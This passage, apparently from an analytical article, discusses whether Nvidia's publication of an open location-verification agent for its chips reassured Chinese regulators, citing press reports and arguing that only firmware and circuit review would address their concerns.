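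There is no public sign that the open agent has reassured Chinese officials. In July 2026, four months after the code appeared, The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* still referred to regulators' concerns that Nvidia's chips could pose security risks. In a filing that August, Nvidia said it had sold China only a small quantity of H200s because the Chinese government restricted purchases, according to an Associated Press report relayed by Gândul's *Cea mai valoroasă companie de cipuri din lume, Nvidia*. The state newspaper's report, *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), repeated Huang's statement to the Senate that Fleet Intelligence would help catch smugglers but did not mention that the agent was open.

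This case is a weak test of whether openness can persuade a rival. China wants to build up its own chip industry, so it might restrict Nvidia's products even if it fully trusted them. Some Chinese buyers are also less cautious than the regulator. The Wire China found that some military-linked institutions had asked for Nvidia chips by name in tenders.

Publishing the agent also doesn't answer China's original question, because the regulator asked what was inside the H20 and the agent is a program that runs outside it. Since November, Nvidia has also promoted the service as a way to help American officials enforce export controls, which does little to reassure China, the target of those controls. To address the regulator's concern directly, Nvidia would have to let Chinese engineers examine the firmware and circuits, much as Huawei let British reviewers read its source code. Those engineers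 might then find a way around the location check.
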